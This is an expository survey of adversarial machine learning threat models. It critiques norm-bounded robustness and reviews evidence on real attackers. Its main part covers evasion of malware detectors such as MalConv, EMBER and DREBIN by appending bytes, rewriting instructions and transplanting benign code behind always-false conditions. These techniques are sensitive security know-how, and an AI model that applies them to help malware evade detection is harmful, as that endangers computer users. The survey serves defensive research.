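If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network has an expected accuracy of (1 − p) × 95.2%, since its robust accuracy at 8/255 is about zero. The adversarially trained network has an expected accuracy of (1 − p) × 87.3% + p × 45.8%, which is higher only if p is more than about 15%. For the best model on RobustBench in April 2026, the break-even share against the same undefended network is about 2%, though a larger undefended network would be a fairer comparison and would raise that figure. Better defences now sacrifice less accuracy on clean images, but the formula counts only attackers who keep their changes within the 8/255 bound.

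Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that go outside the norm bound. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its l_∞ limit of 0.3, and required only that each picture still clearly show the original digit. One attack changed only background pixels more than a distance of 2 from any stroke, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Another drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. It found an error after a median of 6 queries, without using the model's parameters.

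### What the records show

Hypothetical examples can't show what attackers actually do. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when this public collection held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. These counts may understate how common attacks are, because victims may not notice or report a successful evasion.

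The researchers then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare a screenshot of a web page with the real brand's logo and layout. They restricted the search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because its scores were inconclusive. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

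The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some pages used more than one:

- 25 changed the style of the company name
- 23 blurred the logo
- 20 used cropping
- 16 left out the company name
- 13 showed no logo, and 12 showed a different one
- 11 stretched the logo

Several of these tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Cropping a screenshot or replacing a logo also changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the evidence counts against using the norm ball to describe phishing, as well as against assuming that phishers use gradients.

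Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient, and they write on the paper's poster that real attackers may do so, though nobody can prove it yet. The sample also includes only pages with inconclusive scores, so it would miss a fully successful attack, which would have made the detector confident that the page was legitimate. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but poor evidence that gradient attacks are rare among the pages that got past the detector.

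Other reviews and studies disagree partly because they count different things as adversarial attacks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) concludes that phishers are turning to adversarial techniques, but adds that their methods come from knowledge of phishing and may differ from those of computer vision. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. It gives several reasons to discount such cases, including that some attacks would not achieve what a real attacker wants. In other cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would do so.

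More recent work has not settled the question. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks the detector with a gradient-guided search but acknowledges that real attackers may work without gradients, so it also models an attacker who tries random neighbouring inputs and keeps the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect intrusions from network traffic. Outsiders cannot see these systems' gradients, the systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and the features they measure constrain one another. The paper considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. Its claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it does not add independent evidence.

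### What an attack costs

Gradient attacks may be rare even though they take little computation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the calculation costs a criminal less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark for defenders to recognise. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detection.

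Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include such costs. An attack is likely if its benefit to the attacker is large and its cost is small. The risk to the defender depends on that likelihood and on the damage. In the simplest case, a defence that costs x and stops an attack completely is worth buying if

x < q · y,

where q is the probability of the attack and y is the damage it would do. A devastating attack that nobody is likely to attempt may not justify an expensive defence. The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss, so the two sides are not playing a zero-sum game.

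Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on each of seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries, and the other three teams used 343, 608 and 9,982. But the winning team was two security scientists who submitted their last entry on day 42, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of the work. The attack with the fewest queries may therefore have taken the most human time, although the comparison of days is rough because the winners deliberately waited to see what their rivals would do.

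On a large platform, an attacker may not even be able to make the queries. Facebook checks a post in four layers. The first looks for automation and blocks many rapid queries. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, and this is where Facebook mainly uses the deep learning models that researchers usually attack. A spammer who is blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

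Attackers can also succeed when the classifier is right. In an attack by Xiao and colleagues, the system shrinks a picture into one that shows something different, and the model correctly labels the shrunken version. Nassi and colleagues stopped real cars with flat "phantom" figures because the cars give priority to anything with a human outline. An l_p limit on the model's input describes neither attack well.

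In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the capabilities of those attacking predictive models, such as classifiers, by what they can control or access: training data, training labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time, the source code, and queries to the model. Norm-ball research studies one of these capabilities, changing inputs at test time. The list does not specify how large a change must be, so anyone who uses it for a particular system still has to decide which inputs the attacker can produce.

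Research has concentrated on images more than the threats justify. Apruzzese and colleagues checked all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88, 63% used image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious motive. A fifth experimented on real systems. Three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none of those figures included human labour.

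### The case for the norm ball

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, agree that the norm-ball threat model is very limited and does not match real threats perfectly, but they still defend it. They answer the point about gradients with Kerckhoffs' principle: cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except a small secret, such as a key, that the owner can easily replace. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not true. What criminals do today is also a poor guide to what they could do once someone publishes a convenient tool.

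Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a rule for research, though they think companies with limited budgets are right to deal with common threats first. But the principle only supports assuming that the attacker knows the model. It gives no reason to assume that the attacker will make only small changes, the assumption Gilmer and colleagues criticise.

Carlini and colleagues also argue, as Rando and colleagues did later, that a model that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. B is again the norm ball, and V the set of inputs that a real attacker can present without changing the correct answer. More options can only help the attacker, so

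robust accuracy over V ≤ robust accuracy over B ∩ V.

If the ball B lies entirely inside V, a low score in the ball proves that the model is weak against the real attacker. This condition roughly holds for someone who uploads a picture to a website and can set every pixel value, provided the budget is too small to change the picture's meaning.

For many other attackers, part of B lies outside V, and the model's errors may all be in that part. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the objection that the norm ball makes the attacker too weak, by imposing limits that real attackers do not face, and too strong, by assuming complete control over the model's input. A vandal who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not choose the value of every pixel in a passing car's camera image. For malware, the ball may also contain feature vectors that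 match no working program. Formal rules for valid program edits can exclude these vectors.

A low score in the ball is also a poor predictor of which of two models will do better against other attacks. The ordinary ConvNeXt network that Kaufmann and colleagues tested had no robustness in the ball, but on average it did almost as well against unforeseen attacks as an adversarially trained one. A defender who expects only unforeseen attacks would have little reason to prefer the adversarially trained network.

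A precise definition lets researchers measure progress. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model. If researchers claim that a defence withstands l_2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack with larger ones may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. Precise definitions also helped researchers expose defences that merely masked their gradients.

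Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work found less robust than first reported, and attribute this to a robustness measure that is too hard to compute. They say Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best defences only optimised the toy measure and did not seem to help with other problems. Kang and colleagues later found more transfer at small perturbation budgets, though it declined at large ones.

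Other threat models can also be precise. Engstrom and colleagues could check every rotation and shift in their grid, which is impossible for the points in a norm ball. Mangal and colleagues reply that there is no general formal way to specify when two pictures mean the same thing. They add that researchers can apply the same norm limit to the settings of a transformation, which is a good argument for keeping the methods, but not for keeping the pixel ball.

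The benchmark also has uses unrelated to attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search for the worst case might find one quickly. Carlini and colleagues add that adversarial examples reveal a large gap between people and models that can otherwise match or beat them. Mangal and colleagues argue that if a meaningless perturbation changes the label, the model is relying on something irrelevant, much as a model might call a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They also cite work that links l_p robustness to better transfer learning and more interpretable predictions.

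Gilmer and colleagues accept these reasons and suggest presenting such research as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Scientific uses also depend on the choice of threat model. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value will withstand camera noise of that size, but it may still fail in fog.

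## Executable files and why byte distance says little about behaviour

A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255, the same range as a pixel value in an image file, so one can compute an l_p distance between two programs. This distance is much harder to interpret than the distance between two images, because a computer executes the file, and the effect of changing a byte depends on its position and on how the rest of the file uses it.

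### How Windows reads a program file

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, describe its parts in the order in which they appear in the file:

- The DOS header and stub are left over from an older Microsoft operating system. Modern Windows needs only two values from this header: a two-byte signature, the letters MZ, and a pointer to the main header.
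- The PE header and the "optional" header (which every program must have, despite its name) contain general information, such as the type of processor and where to find the list of functions that the program borrows from Windows.
- The section table has one entry for each section. The entry gives the section's name, its offset (its position in the file, counted in bytes from the start), the memory address where it belongs, and whether the program may write to it or execute it.
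- The sections hold the program itself. Usually one contains the code, and others contain variables and constants.

Any data after the last section is called the overlay. When a user starts the program, Windows checks the signature, follows the pointer to the main header, reads the section table, copies each section to its address in memory, and begins executing at the entry point given in the headers.

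Each section must start at a multiple of a fixed number, called the file alignment, so compilers fill the gaps with zeros. Take a tiny program with an alignment of 512 bytes:

| Part | Offsets | Bytes in use | Unused bytes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0 to 1,023 | varies | varies |
| Code | 1,024 to 2,559 | 1,300 | 236 |
| Data | 2,560 to 3,583 | 700 | 324 |
| Overlay | from 3,584 | none | none |

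The 560 unused bytes in the code and data sections can normally take any value without affecting the program. But if the first letter of the signature changes from M (77) to N (78), an l_∞ change of 1/255, Windows will not run the file.

### How MalConv turns bytes into numbers

MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program and estimates the probability that it is malicious. It is a static detector, meaning it examines the file without running it. MalConv learns its features from the bytes, whereas many other detectors use features designed by experts, such as the list of imported functions.

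The network reads up to two megabytes of a file. It cuts off longer files and pads shorter ones with a special symbol, so each position holds one of 257 possible symbols. A lookup table called an embedding replaces each symbol with a vector of eight numbers learned in training. Demetrio and colleagues explain that bytes are categories with no defined distance between them, and that the embedding should place bytes with similar roles close together. The vectors for 116 and 117 may therefore be farther apart than the vectors for 116 and 3.

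The lookup table prevents an attacker from taking a gradient step on the bytes. The gradient shows how the malware score would change if one of the eight numbers moved slightly, but no byte corresponds to the slightly moved vector. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the nearest neighbour of byte A at (0, 0) is byte B at (0.9, 0.8). The gradient at A shows that increasing the first number would lower the score. A step of 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0), which rounds back to A, so the step is undone. A step of 1 leads to (1, 0), which rounds to B. But B also differs from A by 0.8 in the second number, and the gradient gives no reason to expect that this change would lower the score.

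Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, got around this by computing the gradient for the vector and then choosing a real byte whose vector lay in roughly the right direction. This is a heuristic because it assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from one byte's vector to another's.

After the embedding, MalConv divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes, about 4,195 in all, and applies 128 filters to each block. For each filter it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file. At most 128 blocks therefore contribute to the result, and the network discards their positions in the file. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes this as a significant weakness, because blocks appended to a file can displace the original ones.

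### Three edits to a program

Programmers often write bytes in hexadecimal (base 16), marked with 0x, so 116 is 0x74 and 117 is 0x75. On the x86 processors in most Windows computers, 0x74 is the opcode (the code for an operation) that means "jump if the two values just compared were equal", and 0x75 means "jump if they were not equal". Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one and jumps to the welcome screen if they match. If someone changes that jump's opcode from 0x74 to 0x75, the program will reject the correct password and accept every wrong one.

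That edit has an l_0 size of 1 and an l_∞ size of 1/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would also let an attacker turn 0x74 into any of twelve other conditional jumps, because the values from 0x70 to 0x7F are all short jumps with different conditions. The byte's meaning also depends on its context, since 0x74 in text is the letter "t".

Suppose someone appends a megabyte of unused data to the file. Windows loads only what the section table lists, so the program behaves as before, with exceptions such as installers that read their own file. The l_p distance between the two files isn't defined until both are padded to the same length. After padding, they differ in 1,048,576 positions. Their edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, is also 1,048,576.

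Edit distance and position-by-position comparison give very different results when a single byte is inserted near the start of a file. For example, inserting 9 after the first number in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 1, 9, 2, 3, 4. The edit distance is one, but everything after the insertion has moved, so the sequences differ at every position after the first. In a program of a million bytes, almost a million positions could differ, although long runs of zeros would still match.

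In the tiny program above, inserting a byte at offset 600 moves the code to offset 1,025, but the section table still gives 1,024. Windows then copies the code into memory one byte out of place and starts executing at the wrong byte, so the program almost certainly crashes. Inserting the same byte at the end of the file also gives an edit distance of one, but the program works as before.

Different byte sequences can also do the same thing. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an instruction that adds 16 to a stored value and an equivalent one that subtracts −16. Each instruction is three bytes long, and two of the bytes differ, one by 40 and the other by 224.

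| Edit | Positions that differ | Edit distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x74 becomes 0x75 | 1 | 1 | One branch reverses |
| Add 16 becomes subtract −16 | 2 | 2 | Same, if nothing later reads the side effects |
| Append one megabyte | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | Normally the same |
| Insert a byte near the start | Almost all later ones | 1 | Program almost certainly fails |
| Insert a byte at the very end | 1 | 1 | Normally the same |

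Edit distance suits sequences better than an l_p norm because inserting one byte counts as one edit, even though it shifts every byte after it. Some later robustness proofs use edit distance for this reason. However, a harmless edit and one that breaks the program can still have the same edit distance.

### Which of the image assumptions still hold

The norm-ball definition relies on six assumptions about pictures. For executables, some of these assumptions are false, and others hold only for certain parts of the file or certain detectors.

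Image attacks do not carry over directly to executable files because bytes are "discontinuous in nature" (*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, 2018), whereas pixel values are nearly continuous. Demetrio and colleagues explain that an attack that searches entirely among embedding vectors and converts them to bytes only at the end may find vectors that fool the network, but lose the effect in the conversion.

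The assumption that each coordinate can change independently holds only in parts of the file. An attacker can set each byte in the overlay, in the gaps between sections and in most of the old DOS header without adjusting anything else. Bytes in code and most header entries can't be changed independently, because an instruction may span several bytes and the section table has to match the layout. According to Suciu and colleagues, any change to a byte could break the program, since neighbouring bytes depend on one another. Most points in a norm ball around a program are therefore not working programs.

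An attacker can compute gradients for the embedding vectors but not for the bytes, and some detectors have no gradients. EMBER, a public dataset covering 1.1 million program files, comes with a detector made of decision trees. The trees apply a series of yes-or-no splits to 2,381 features designed by experts, so a tiny change in a feature usually doesn't affect the output. An attacker therefore has to query the detector or transfer an attack from another model.

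How easy projection is depends on the set of allowed files. An attacker can easily stay within a rule such as "change at most 10,000 bytes at the end". But if the rule is "produce a program that behaves the same", no general method can find the nearest allowed file, or even check whether a given file is allowed. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, note that the equivalence of two programs is undecidable in general, so their formal account of valid changes relies on tests.

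Norm-bounded robustness assumes that a small change to an input leaves its meaning unchanged. This holds for most photographs at the usual budget, but it fails for programs even at the smallest possible change, as the altered signature and the reversed jump both show. Shrinking the budget can't fix this, because bytes take only whole values and any l_∞ budget below one allows no change at all.

The attacker starts with a malicious file that already works, but doesn't have to stay close to it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) points out that attackers already transform whole files by packing them, or compressing or encrypting the program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. The survey also notes that then-recent attacks assumed the attacker can only add content. That assumption makes it easier to keep the file working, but it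 is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

### What the evasion studies measured

Researchers have edited thousands of real malware files to see whether detectors still catch them. The largest study discussed here, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), ran five automatic editing tools in six configurations and kept the most evasive version of each file. The edits included changing header fields, adding imports and sections, appending content, replacing instructions, and packing the file.

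| Study | Detector | Malicious files attacked | Kind of edit | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | MalConv, about 6,600 training files | 200 | 10,000 bytes appended | 60% |
| Suciu and colleagues | MalConv, 900,000 training files | 400 | 10,000 bytes appended | 33% |
| Suciu and colleagues | MalConv, 900,000 training files | 400 | Gaps between sections | 15% |
| Suciu and colleagues | MalConv, 12.5 million training files | 400 | 10,000 bytes appended | 71% |
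| Suciu and colleagues | MalConv, 12.5 million training files | 400 | Gaps between sections | 28% |
| Lucas and colleagues | Three byte-based networks | 100 for each | Instructions rewritten in place | At most 52% |
| Lucas and colleagues | Three byte-based networks | 100 for each | Code moved, file up to 5% larger | 99% to 100% |
| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER decision trees | 18,750, labelled by malware family | Best of six configurations | 98.4% |
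| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER decision trees | 25,204, labelled by malware type | Best of six configurations | 92.2% |

These rates can't be used to rank the edits, because the files, detectors and alarm thresholds all differ. Kolosnjaji and colleagues counted a file as malware if its score was at least 0.5, while Lucas and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of benign files would raise an alarm. Lucas and colleagues also attacked each file ten times, and in the table, a file counts as evading detection if any attempt worked.

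Kolosnjaji and colleagues let the attack change up to 10,000 padding bytes appended to the file, a kind of l_0 budget. This was about 1% of the million bytes that their version of MalConv read. Random bytes were not effective, so the result depended on which bytes the attack chose. The researchers warned that their small training set and shorter input might have made MalConv easier to evade.

Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce this attack. None of their altered files evaded the detector, but they filled short files with the special padding symbol, whereas Kolosnjaji and colleagues used zeros. The rates in the table come from a one-step attack that Suciu and colleagues based on the fast gradient sign method. It evaded a version of MalConv trained on 8,598 files 1% of the time, and a more accurate version trained on 12.5 million files 71% of the time. Suciu and colleagues suggest that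 a network trained on more data learns more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient more informative.

Other results for the same architecture also vary. Demetrio and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original attack, found that appending bytes was quite effective against MalConv. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that an attack with 10,000 bytes reduced an ordinary MalConv's detection rate only from 94.2% to 85.0%. A robustness figure for "MalConv with 10,000 added bytes" means little without details of the training data and attack algorithm.

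Suciu and colleagues achieved 27% evasion by editing about 1,000 bytes in gaps and about 20% by appending a similar number. The gaps are close to the program's real content, so changing a byte there can affect a block that already matters to MalConv. However, an average file had only about 2,000 such bytes, which limited the attack.

Suciu and colleagues also limited the embedding of each byte in the gaps to an l_2 ball around its original vector. This brings back the norm ball, but in a space that the network learned and that would change with retraining. The limit only controls how many bytes the attack changes. It isn't needed to keep the program working, since a byte in a gap can take any value.

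Demetrio and colleagues tested 104 malicious files on MalConv, four versions of a deeper byte-based network and the EMBER decision trees. Changing 58 bytes of the unused DOS header weakened MalConv but had little effect on the others. Appending bytes barely affected the deeper network, which reads only a file's first 100 kilobytes, so its input excludes anything added to the end of a larger file. It was vulnerable to edits that moved the program's real content to a different offset, probably because it had learned to associate certain patterns with certain positions. These edits added bytes equal to about 2% of what the network reads.

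None of the attacks developed on the neural networks transferred to the decision trees. The only attack that worked on the trees added content taken from benign programs. Moving the content worked poorly against MalConv when the attack followed gradients, because the gradients were mostly zero in the new space, but it succeeded when the attack used only queries. The failure of the gradient attack was therefore not evidence of robustness, as is also true of image classifiers with masked gradients.

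A defender can remove or ignore much of the unused space in a file, so Lucas and colleagues edited the instructions that the program runs. One type of edit replaced instructions with equivalent ones of the same length. The other moved pieces of code and filled the space left behind with instructions that have no overall effect. Two of the three target networks were trained on 278,316 recent files and detected about 95% to 96% of malware at the strict threshold.

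Random edits of the same kinds fooled a network on at most four of the 100 files, even with 200 variants of each file. When the attack kept only the edits that moved the embedding vectors in a useful direction, almost all the files evaded detection. An attack that used only queries succeeded against the three networks on 95%, 92% and 59% of the files. Random noise within a norm ball is also nearly harmless compared with guided changes, but here every candidate was supposed to be a working program.

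Lucas and colleagues then submitted altered versions of 95 other malicious files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The median number of products that detected a file fell from 55 of 68 to between 33 and 36. One well-known product missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack. Packing the originals with a popular tool raised the median to 59, perhaps because products treat packing itself as suspicious.

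The attack was much weaker against detectors that represent a program as a graph of the possible paths through its code. *Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2020) reports that this kind of attack evaded them less than 10% of the time, though with far fewer attempts per file. Most of the edits leave the graph almost unchanged, even when they change many bytes.

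Counting the bytes changed to evade a malware detector is not a reliable way to measure its robustness, even though it resembles measuring the smallest successful perturbation of an image. *MAB-Malware* (2020) describes a tool that edits a file until it evades detection and then removes every edit that was not needed. Edits of only a few bytes had almost no effect on the two machine learning detectors, whereas one antivirus product relied on a hash of the code, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte does. The paper warns that this does not make the machine learning detectors more robust, because the tool evaded them more easily. Košťál and Jureček cite the paper's own evasion rates as 74% to 97% against open-source machine learning detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial products. An attacker can easily add a large block of harmless content, so a detector that requires more changed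 bytes may still be easier to evade.

The evasion rates of 98.4% and 92.2% for the 2026 dataset depend heavily on the target, so they are weaker evidence that malware detectors are easy to evade than they appear. The EMBER model dates from 2018 and detected only 42% and 73% of the unaltered files in the two collections. Its successor, EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of the unaltered files in the first collection, and the tools had relatively little success against it. Most of the leading antivirus products also resisted the edited files fairly well. Keeping the best of six results for each file raised the rates further, although a real attacker could do the same.

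Košťál and Jureček preferred altered programs no more than 1.5 times the size of the original but accepted larger ones if necessary. One tool increased file size by more than 1,000% on average in the second collection, and another produced some files of over a gigabyte, which they discarded. They write an altered program as X + δ, the notation for images, although adding byte sequences position by position requires them to have the same length.

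### How often anyone ran the altered files

Most of these evasion rates include files that nobody ran. Kolosnjaji et al. and Suciu et al. relied on the PE format to guarantee that their edits did not change a program's behaviour. Demetrio et al. used a Windows virtual machine to check the types of edit while developing them, but did not test every altered file. Of the nine query-based attacks they compared, including their own, seven had no validation step and two ran the files in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does.

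Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the modified programs still worked, and they acknowledge that supposedly safe tools sometimes produce faulty programs. One tool returned the same output for different input files 332 times in the first collection and 2,143 times in the second. It returned the input unchanged in another 59 and 443 cases, respectively. They removed these files, which were easy to find by comparing outputs. A program that loads but no longer does its job would have been much harder to notice. *MAB-Malware* also found that the set of edits in Gym-Malware, an influential earlier tool, "is not safe".

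Counting broken files makes an attack look more successful than it is. If 98.4% of the files evade a detector but only 90% of those still work, the attacker's real success rate is about 89%. A detector may be right to label a broken file benign, just as a classifier is right to call a stop sign repainted as a yield sign a yield sign. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* argues instead that a detector should quarantine malware even if it doesn't run as intended. Under that rule, broken files that get past the detector count as successful evasions, but the evasion rate no longer measures how much working malware gets through.

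Among the studies in the table, Lucas and colleagues did the most careful tests of whether altered programs still worked. They required an altered program to produce the same output as the original and make the same requests to the operating system in the same order. They checked ten ordinary programs by hand, ran the built-in tests of an altered stress-testing program, and ran ten altered malware files in a sandbox. All ten malware files tried to reach the same hosts, files and system settings as before. If the ten were a random sample, this result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Some malware also detects sandboxes and hides its behaviour, so matching sandbox records do not prove that two programs would do the same thing on a victim's computer.

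## Defining attacks by valid transformations

A distance limit is a poor way to define attacks on software, because it excludes large edits that leave a program working and allows small ones that make it crash. Pierazzi and colleagues instead define attacks by which edits are allowed. The attacker changes a working program in ways that keep it working, and succeeds if the detector mislabels the result. The definition does not use the l_p norm of the change.

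### Programs and feature vectors

The problem space Z is the set of real objects, such as pictures, documents or apps. The feature space X is the set of number vectors that a classifier operates on. The feature mapping φ turns an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z).

DREBIN, a malware detector for Android apps, has a simple feature mapping. It checks an app for a long list of components, such as permissions, web addresses and the names of screens, and records 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent. A linear classifier then adds up the weights of the components present and labels the app malicious if the total is above a threshold.

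An attacker who knows the weights can easily work out which entries of x to change, but turning the new vector back into an app is harder. Many apps share a vector, because φ ignores everything not on the list. Other vectors match no usable app. For example, a vector of zeros probably matches no app that a user could open, since even the nearly empty test app that Pierazzi and colleagues built had three features: a main screen and the two entries that let the user start it.

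This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and its difficulty depends on φ. If the features are the internal signals of an image network, nobody can invert φ exactly, but φ is differentiable, so an attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change the pixels. DREBIN's mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker can use the classifier's weights to choose promising features, but must then search for edits that produce them.

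### Four constraints on an edit

Let T be a sequence of edits and T(z) the altered object. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack to specify four constraints:

1. Available transformations: which edits the attacker can make automatically. An attacker might be able to add code but not remove it.
2. Preserved semantics: what the altered object must still do. Since no algorithm can settle this for every program, the attacker chooses a set of tests and treats two programs as equivalent if they pass all of them.
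3. Plausibility: what makes the altered object look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: which clean-up steps the attack must survive, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs.

Earlier attacks on Android detectors often failed at least one of these. Grosse and colleagues added lines only to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a defender could find and delete permissions that no code used. Yang and colleagues moved real code between apps, which broke most of them. The apps failed after about ten changes on average.

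The usual attack on a picture fits the same framework, with the norm limit doing the work of two constraints.

| Constraint | Norm-ball attack on a picture | Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on an app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Set any pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255 | Add code from benign apps |
| Preserved semantics | l_p limit | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The same l_p limit | The code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
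| Robustness to preprocessing | Usually not considered | The added code survives the removal of redundant code |

For software, no single number can replace the second and third constraints, because the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect.

### Code that brings its own dependencies

Write Γ for the four constraints together, and t for the label that the attacker wants. Let f_t(x) be the highest score of any other label minus the score of t, so that it is negative when the classifier outputs t. The attack is then

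minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) = f_t(x + δ + η), over all T for which T(z) satisfies Γ.

Here δ is the change the attacker wanted to make to the features, and η holds the side-effect features, which change only because the edited object must satisfy Γ.

Take a detector with four features and a threshold of zero:

| Feature | Weight | Original app | Planned | After a valid edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
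| Contains a certain web address | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| May use the network | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the phone's identity | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants to add only the web address, so δ = (0, 1, 0, 0), which would make the app look benign. To get realistic code, the attacker copies a benign app's function for contacting this address. The function needs network permission and uses other code that reads the phone's identity, so η = (0, 0, 1, 1). The detector still labels the app malicious.

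Side effects depend on the app that receives the code. If the app already had network permission, the same function would give η = (0, 0, 0, 1). Side effects can also help the attacker. If network permission had a weight of −0.3, the final score would be −0.5.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the correction that projection makes in an ordinary gradient attack. A simple formula can return a point to a norm ball, but no formula exists for returning to the set of valid programs. Some attackers therefore start with random edits and use the detector's responses to learn which ones to keep. Others use the gradient to choose the features, then look for edits that roughly produce them.

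### When a valid attack exists

Let Ω be the set of feature changes that the constraints allow. Every valid edit must produce a change in Ω, but Ω may also contain changes that no valid edit can produce.

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. A successful attack on the real object can exist only if one exists in feature space:

there is a δ in Ω with f_t(x + δ) < 0.

If a valid T succeeds, then φ(T(z)) − x is a change in Ω that fools the classifier. A defender who could rule out every successful δ in Ω would therefore rule out every valid attack. This holds only if Ω contains every change that valid edits can produce. Grosse and colleagues limited their attacker to 20 changed features, and a proof for that limit would not cover an attacker who can change 21.

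For a sufficient condition, the second theorem adds that the attacker can produce every allowed change exactly:

for every δ in Ω there is a T such that T(z) satisfies Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

An attack needs only one successful δ with a matching edit. Pierazzi and colleagues still require every change δ to have one, because the attacker may not know in advance which changes do.

Pixels meet this condition with almost no adjustment. If x is the list of pixel values, adding δ to the picture produces x + δ. Each value can change without affecting the others, so η = 0. The only adjustment is rounding to whole pixel levels. An attacker who finds a successful point in the ball already has the adversarial picture, which explains why image researchers rarely needed to separate the two spaces.

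Software can meet the condition for only some features, such as the bytes appended to a Windows program, and the attacker can then restrict the search to those features.

### Evading DREBIN and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the framework on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, 17,625 of them malicious. They attacked DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which caps the size of every weight so that an attacker has to change more features. Suppose an app's score is 1.0 above the threshold. Adding one benign feature with a weight of −1.2 would evade an ordinary linear detector, but if no weight can exceed 0.2 in size, the attacker needs at least six features.

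The attack transplants code from benign apps into malicious ones:

1. Pick the 500 features that most strongly suggest a benign app, and collect up to five pieces of code for each. A piece includes the statement that uses the feature, the functions it calls and the code that prepares its inputs.
2. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it really brings, and discard any piece that would raise the malware score overall.
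3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, leaving out features that it already has.
4. Select pieces until the predicted score is low enough, insert them all at once and check the finished app.

Each inserted piece of code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it should never run. To keep an automatic clean-up from detecting this, Pierazzi and colleagues built the conditions from logic puzzles that are hard to solve, and none was true in 100 million trials. They also excluded any piece that would add more than one permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.

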